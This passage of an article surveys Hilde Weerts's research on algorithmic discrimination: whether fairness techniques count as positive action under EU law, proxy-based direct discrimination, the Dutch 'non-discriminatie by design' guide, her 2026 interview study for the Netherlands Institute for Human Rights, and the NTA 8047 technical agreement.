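Separate cut-offs closely resemble that last policy, because they can lead an employer to invite a woman and reject a man with a higher score. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) concluded that, if such techniques count as positive action, few are likely to be lawful. An employer could perhaps treat scores within 0.05 of each other as equal and then prefer the woman, provided someone also considered each applicant's circumstances.

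Their main argument, however, is that many fairness techniques are not positive action. Calling them preferential treatment assumes that the system was neutral before anyone intervened, and they give reasons to doubt that. The data may be biased. If managers rate women's work five points too low, adding five points removes a penalty without giving women an advantage. The model may also be less accurate for a small group. Giving that group's examples more weight in training can sometimes improve predictions for the group without making them worse for anyone else.

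Even when predictions are accurate, people must choose how to use them. Austria's public employment service used a model to direct extra support to job seekers with middling prospects, and gave less to those with the worst. The service called this system objective. Sweden uses such predictions to give more support to the people with the worst prospects.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took a similar view in 2023, when the dating app Breeze asked whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The Institute judged that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act.

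It is hard to know how much to correct. If women's ratings are 12 points lower and managers' bias accounts for only five of those points, an algorithm that closes the whole gap gives women a seven-point preference. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone how much of the gap comes from bias. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that algorithms that enforce demographic parity may overcorrect and become positive action. Their argument therefore protects a company that replaces a biased target variable better than one that simply equalises its selection rates.

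They also doubt that there is a natural line between preventing discrimination and positive action, because where the line falls depends on which state of society people treat as normal. They suggest replacing the duty to refrain from discrimination with a duty to take active steps against it. Developers would have to justify a target variable that is associated with a protected characteristic, take account of differences in accuracy, and justify how they turn predictions into decisions. One model is employers' existing duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. The new duty would encourage companies to look for problems they now have reason to avoid finding, but it is a proposal for new law and would not protect a company today against a claim from a rejected man.

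### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

Weerts wrote *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) with the lawyers Aislinn Kelly-Lyth and Jeremias Adams-Prassl and the computer scientist Reuben Binns. They argued that a company can sometimes commit direct discrimination in the EU even if it leaves protected characteristics out of its model, since direct discrimination there does not require intent. Many researchers have assumed that leaving out these characteristics is enough to avoid direct discrimination.

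The classification matters because it determines which defences are available. Suppose a ride-hailing company uses face recognition that fails more often for some ethnic groups. The company could defend itself against a claim of indirect discrimination by arguing that it has no other feasible way to keep passengers safe. There is generally no such defence to direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats*, for example, the CJEU ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums even though sex helps to predict claims.

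Weerts and colleagues propose two conditions for treating the use of a proxy as direct discrimination. The proxy must have an "inextricable link" to the protected characteristic, and the model's use of it must contribute significantly to someone's worse treatment. A model might be able to infer skin colour from a photograph, for instance, without using it in its decision.

The CJEU has found an inextricable link between pregnancy and sex, but not between country of birth and ethnic origin, because people born in one country may have different ethnic origins. From such cases, Weerts and colleagues infer that a strong correlation is not enough to establish such a link. Roughly, it must be possible to say that the person would not have met the criterion without the protected characteristic. In one British case, a swimming pool was free for people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65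 for men, so a man of 62 had to pay only because he was a man.

To show how developers could look for such proxies, they searched the Adult census data. One variable records each person's relationship to the head of the household. The category "husband" contains 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" contains 2,328 women and three men. These categories almost certainly have an inextricable link to sex. Yet the overall association between the variable and sex was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, because other categories, such as "own child", contain many people of both sexes. A developer who checked only the overall figure could miss these two proxies.

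A proxy can also combine several variables. If a boys' school began to admit girls in 2000, attendance alone does not reveal someone's sex, but attendance combined with a 1990 graduation date does. A complex model may learn such combinations without its developers noticing. To test whether a model uses a simple proxy, a developer can change "husband" to "wife" and see whether the score changes. This is much harder with a photograph, because the developer would need images that differ only in skin colour.

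The framework's weak point is the strict link it requires, which the CJEU has never spelled out. The CJEU has said that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief may be direct religious discrimination, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the case law is inconsistent and present their framework as a way to find the clearest cases, so a model that passes their tests may still discriminate directly. The tests can also produce false alarms, because searching enough combinations of variables will turn up some apparent proxies by chance.

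The CJEU returned to the question of ethnic origin on 18 December 2025. The court's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025) describes a Danish law that aims to reduce the share of public family housing in certain areas. One criterion for choosing these areas is that "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents over the past five years. According to EU Law Analysis (2026), the Advocate General considered this direct discrimination, but the judges did not fully adopt that opinion. They left the final decision to the Danish court because the case depended on the interpretation of Danish law, as Atalay notes in *When Context Disappears* (2026).

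LatestLY's *Denmark's Ghetto Law Faces Scrutiny After EU Court Ruling* reports that, according to the judges, ethnic origin depends on several factors, and neither nationality nor country of birth is enough on its own to determine it. This makes it harder to treat a single variable, such as country of birth, as an inextricable proxy for ethnic origin. It may still be possible to argue that several variables together form such a proxy, but developers have no rule for telling when they do.

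## Advice to Dutch public bodies and public views on AI

Public bodies wanted advice on discrimination by algorithms because of two Dutch cases. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority's campaign against fraud hit parents of non-Dutch descent harder than those of Dutch descent. At the student finance agency DUO, an algorithm led to more checks on students with a non-Western migration background, and staff added to the difference. According to an audit that Weerts cites, staff picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or other European origin. Replacing the algorithm with human judgment would therefore not have solved the problem.

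### The 2021 guide

In 2019 the Ministry of the Interior promised to investigate how developers could build public values into AI systems, starting with non-discrimination. It commissioned researchers from Tilburg University, TU/e and the Free University of Brussels, who worked with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Weerts wrote the resulting guide, *non-discriminatie by design* (2021), with Bart van der Sloot, Esther Keymolen and others.

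Guidelines on AI and discrimination already existed but had little effect in practice. In the research report behind the guide, which has the same title, van der Sloot, Keymolen and colleagues suggested some reasons. Lawyers and policymakers had often written the guidelines in language that engineers found hard to use. The law is also mostly used to judge decisions after they are made, whereas developers need to know what to do beforehand.

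The guide therefore turns the legal test into questions for project leaders to discuss in six phases, from defining the problem to evaluating the system. When a team collects data, for example, it should ask whether sales figures measure how good someone is at selling, and whether postcode is a proxy for ethnicity. Tilburg University's *Handbook on non-discriminating algorithms* condenses the advice into ten rules. One is to find out first whether the organisation could achieve its aim without an algorithm. Another is to have outside experts evaluate the system, because an organisation that has invested money and prestige in it is unlikely to be neutral.

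Weerts and her co-authors suggested that teams consider techniques that optimise a fairness metric, and named equalised odds as a way to stop a model from working less well for minorities. But her doctoral research later gave her reasons to distrust such techniques, including the risk of levelling down, and by 2026 she was advising organisations to look for causes first.

Auditdienst Rijk, the central government's audit service, interviewed staff at eight government agencies about the guide for *Bekendheid, toepasbaarheid en toegevoegde waarde handreiking 'non-discriminatie by design'* (2023). None of them used it explicitly when developing algorithms, though several agencies had worked parts of it into their own rules. Staff valued its practical examples, but they already had trouble applying all the existing frameworks and would rather have had an overview of those than another document.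 The ministry had no plan for putting the guide into practice and had not clearly made anyone responsible for it.

### The 2026 report and its interviews

In May 2025 Weerts told Cursor that she wanted to study how people use technology and what problems they run into, and to contribute to better guidelines. Her January 2026 report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights does both. The Institute wanted to know which quantitative methods people commonly use to measure and prevent discrimination by algorithms, how far these methods overlap with the legal test, and how developers use them and with what difficulties.

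Weerts drew on the scientific literature and on interviews with 14 people who work with data in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. Five were data analysts or data scientists, seven were consultants and two were programme managers. The interviews took place between July and September 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The report covers algorithms that sort or select people, and much of it also applies to simple hand-written rules. It does not cover generative AI.

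All 14 interviewees checked whether groups were over- or under-represented in the selection, and examined errors where they could. Hardly anyone used metrics of individual fairness, which are harder to apply. Weerts approached them because they worked on the responsible use of algorithms, so the typical Dutch organisation probably tests less than they do. Interviewees described organisations that sometimes chose not to test at all, for fear of damaging their reputation.

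### Linking a metric to the legal test

A group fairness metric and the legal test for indirect discrimination both compare how groups fare. According to Weerts, four questions determine whether they make the same comparison:

1. Which outcomes does the analysis compare, and do they represent a disadvantage in law?
2. Which personal characteristics does it include, and does the law protect them?
3. Within which population does it compare people, and is this the relevant population in law?
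4. How large a difference leads the organisation to act, and can it justify the difference that remains?

Disadvantage has a broad meaning in law. A fraud check counts as a disadvantage even if it finds nothing, and a higher risk score can count as unequal treatment even for people who stay below the cut-off. Some interviewees' organisations describe the disadvantage in plain language before they choose a metric. Others pick a metric with a ready-made decision tree, and Weerts warns that they still have to explain why the metric suits their algorithm.

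Data on protected characteristics are often missing. Organisations usually know people's age and sex, but EU privacy law forbids them to process sensitive data, such as migration background or sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies. Some have tried postcodes as a rough proxy for migration background. Statistics Netherlands holds better data, and researchers at the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis have built a tool that lets public bodies test an algorithm through a third party, without seeing the sensitive data. But interviewees pointed out that the Statistics Netherlands data do not include religion or sexual orientation.

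The choice of comparison population can change the result. Suppose an agency wants to know whether its fraud checks on small businesses in one sector single out owners of a certain origin. It should compare the owners it checks with all owners in that sector, not with the Dutch population. In a selection process, the applicants are sometimes the wrong comparison group, or nobody knows who they were. In one of Weerts's invented examples, a journalist knows who started a computer science degree with limited places, but not who applied unsuccessfully. Women are 35% of the students and 45% of the school pupils with suitable subjects. The gap points to possible unequal treatment, but the reason may be that fewer women applied. None of the interviewees reported difficulty choosing a population, though that may only be because they used the data they had.

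### No four-fifths rule

No general numerical threshold determines how large a gap is acceptable. Weerts rejects using the four-fifths rule, which sets a minimum ratio of 0.8, in the Netherlands because American employment law does not apply there. She adds that even in the United States, the ratio alone can neither prove nor disprove discrimination.

A fixed ratio would also bypass the objective justification that Dutch and EU law require. A breast cancer screening programme that selects far more women than men fails the rule badly, but the difference in risk can justify it. Selection rates of 25% and 30% pass, with a ratio of 0.83, but may still amount to discrimination if the criterion behind the gap is irrelevant to the decision or if a reasonable alternative would produce a smaller gap. Weerts notes that an alternative can be reasonable even if it costs marginally more or works slightly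 less well.

Someone still has to weigh the algorithm's benefits against the harm, which the interviewees considered one of the biggest challenges. Several said that they, as developers, should not make this decision. The way a difference is presented can also affect the decision, since 30% is five percentage points higher than 25% but also 20% higher. The interviewees wanted examples of good justifications, which are hard to find because organisations mostly discuss their cases behind closed doors.

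### A risk-profiling example

Weerts illustrates the comparison with an invented algorithm that selects 40% of men and 20% of women for checks. The organisation suspects that men break the rules more often, so it looks at offenders and non-offenders separately. Among offenders, the algorithm selects 60% of the men and 50% of the women. Among non-offenders, it selects 10% of both.

Weerts does not give the offence rates, but they follow from these figures. If $p$ is the share of men who offend, then

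$$0.6p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.4$$

and $p$ is 60%. The same calculation for women gives 25%. Out of 1,000 men, the algorithm selects 360 of the 600 offenders and 40 of the 400 others. Out of 1,000 women, it selects 125 of the 250 offenders and 75 of the 750 others. If women offended as often as men, it would select 34% of them. The difference in offending therefore accounts for most of the gap, but not all of it.

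Innocent men and women run the same risk of a check, which is a good argument for the algorithm. But the argument depends on knowing who offended, and an organisation usually knows this only about people it has already checked. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 men and 200 out of 1,000 women break the rules, and inspectors check half the men and a quarter of the women at random. They find 100 male offenders and 50 female offenders. If the organisation treats everyone else as innocent, men appear to offend twice as often, and an algorithm that selects them twice as often appears to be right. Leaving unchecked people out of the data does not usually help, because in practice inspectors choose the cases that look most suspicious.

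Checking a random sample of people would give more reliable labels, and Weerts reports that Dutch organisations increasingly do this. But the interviewees had practical objections. Inspectors see little point in visiting people who are almost certainly innocent, and a bank cannot responsibly lend to someone who probably can't repay. Rare offences also require very large samples. If 1% of people offend, 1,000 random checks will find only about ten offenders, too few to compare groups.

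### Why causes come first

None of the 14 interviewees reported using the standard debiasing methods, such as training a model under a fairness constraint or setting separate cut-offs for groups. Several were reluctant to use them or opposed their use. Weerts also expects these methods to be ineffective in most cases, because they treat a gap between groups the same way whatever caused it.

A model may predict less well for one group because the data omit a factor that matters for that group. For example, gestational diabetes is an important predictor of heart disease in women, so a model without it may predict the disease less well for them. The remedy is to collect the missing information.

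In other cases the labels are wrong. If prejudiced recruiters rejected good applicants, the data do not show which ones, so equalising the error rates may not help the right people. Training the assessors, improving their instructions and collecting new labels would address the problem more directly.

Some causes lie outside the model. Childminders and private landlords often cannot supply data as professionally as childcare chains and housing associations, so their clients may face more checks. One interviewee had seen that certain groups can attract checks because they do not know they owe a payment or because they submit the wrong information. Informing these groups better could prevent such mistakes and the checks that follow.

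This is a convincing case against using the techniques blindly, but weaker evidence that they fail, because the interviews show only that these 14 people avoid them. Treating causes is also difficult. Some interviewees had little say over the target variable, and new variables are often very expensive to collect. If a gap reflects real inequality, the organisation still has to decide what to do about it.

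The Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) turned the findings into advice in *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen*. It recommends that the analysis team include a lawyer, a domain expert and a data scientist. If an algorithm selects a protected group too often without justification and nobody can find a solution, the organisation is not allowed to use it.

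When the statistics are uncertain, as they often are for small groups, the Institute says the organisation should leave the variable out, citing a Dutch motto for drivers, "if in doubt, don't overtake". Weerts's own findings count against relying on this cautious rule. A self-learning model can reproduce the same pattern from other variables, as Amazon's recruitment model did, and leaving out something like gestational diabetes could make predictions worse for the group that needs protection.

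### The AI Act and NTA 8047

Tim Peute, a policy adviser at the Institute, told Cursor in April 2026 that the EU's AI Act also requires AI providers to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias in their data. The Act allows organisations to use sensitive personal data to test high-risk systems for discrimination, under strict conditions that the courts have yet to clarify. The Institute is one of the fundamental rights authorities under the Act. Peute concluded from Weerts's report that assessing bias alone may not be enough and that a regulator should also consider the wider context.

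Many government algorithms are simple rule-based systems that fall outside the Act. For these, the Dutch standards institute NEN published a technical agreement, NTA 8047, in mid-2026. Weerts took part in the project, alongside public bodies, universities, civil society organisations and companies. TNO, a research organisation that helped to develop the agreement, gives the number of participating organisations as 35 in *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026), while Cursor had reported nearly thirty.

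Organisations can use the 65-page agreement much like a checklist. It covers the algorithm's purpose and context, the data and assumptions, testing and monitoring, and transparency and accountability. One minimum requirement is a check for demographic parity. Cor Veenman of TNO explains that if 10% of the population has a migration background, a similar share of the people selected should have one. An organisation that finds a significant deviation must justify it or revise its approach.

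In the risk-profiling example, women make up half of the population but only a third of those selected, so the organisation would have to explain the gap. Using demographic parity to flag gaps like this avoids the main objections to enforcing it as a target. However, its usefulness depends on choosing the right population for comparison, and the national population would be the wrong choice for checks in one business sector.

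NTA 8047 is voluntary, and following it does not guarantee that an algorithm is free of discrimination. According to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026), it describes a method for investigating indirect discrimination that organisations can use alongside existing instruments, such as the College voor de Rechten van de Mens's framework for assessing risk profiling (2025). The agreement offers the concrete steps that Weerts's interviewees wanted, but it also adds to the documents facing agencies that already had too many in 2023. The Ministry of the Interior wants to run pilots to see how the agreement works in practice and which public bodies need to use it.

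### Views on fraud detection and on AI

Weerts told Cursor in 2026 that Amnesty International thinks the government should stop using algorithms to look for fraud because its record with them is so poor. She agreed to some extent, but called herself "still an engineer at heart" and thought the government could use them properly in some cases if it took enough care.

Her interviews give Amnesty's argument some weight, because they showed that even specialists who want to test carefully often lack the data or the support of their organisations. Weerts also questioned whether these algorithms are worth the expense of developing them fully, keeping them running and involving all the necessary experts. She said it might be better to prevent fraud instead. If clearer information would prevent most of the violations at a similar cost, it would be hard to argue legally that an algorithm with unequal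 effects was necessary.

Weerts spoke about AI more broadly in an interview with Cursor in July 2023. Her research was mainly about traditional machine learning, so she was commenting on a neighbouring field. She pointed out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to predict the next word, not to recognise facts, and that it was hard to test because the same prompt could produce different answers. But she did not think that people always need to know how a system works, because thorough testing can show that it is reliable, just as people knew that lemons prevented scurvy before they knew about vitamin C.

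Weerts was more worried about existing harm from AI than about future superintelligence. She said big companies were selling products based on artists' work while the artists got nothing. She was not afraid that AI would wipe out humanity, and thought the climate crisis would do so well before AI could. She argued that too much attention to superintelligence leads people to ignore present damage. This argument is about priorities and does not show that the future risk is small. Wim Nuijten, the scientific director of TU/e's AI institute, also worried about existing harm, but felt like the scientists who had warned of a climate crisis in the 1990s.

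Weerts doubted that AI would make the world fairer in practice, because the major companies had other priorities and were not adopting much of the research on ethical AI. Competition between them had also led them to publish less. She also thought much of the work in academic machine learning was "garbage", because PhD candidates were under pressure to publish too many papers in a short time. She wanted computer scientists to work with other disciplines, and noted that social scientists had been studying bias for decades.
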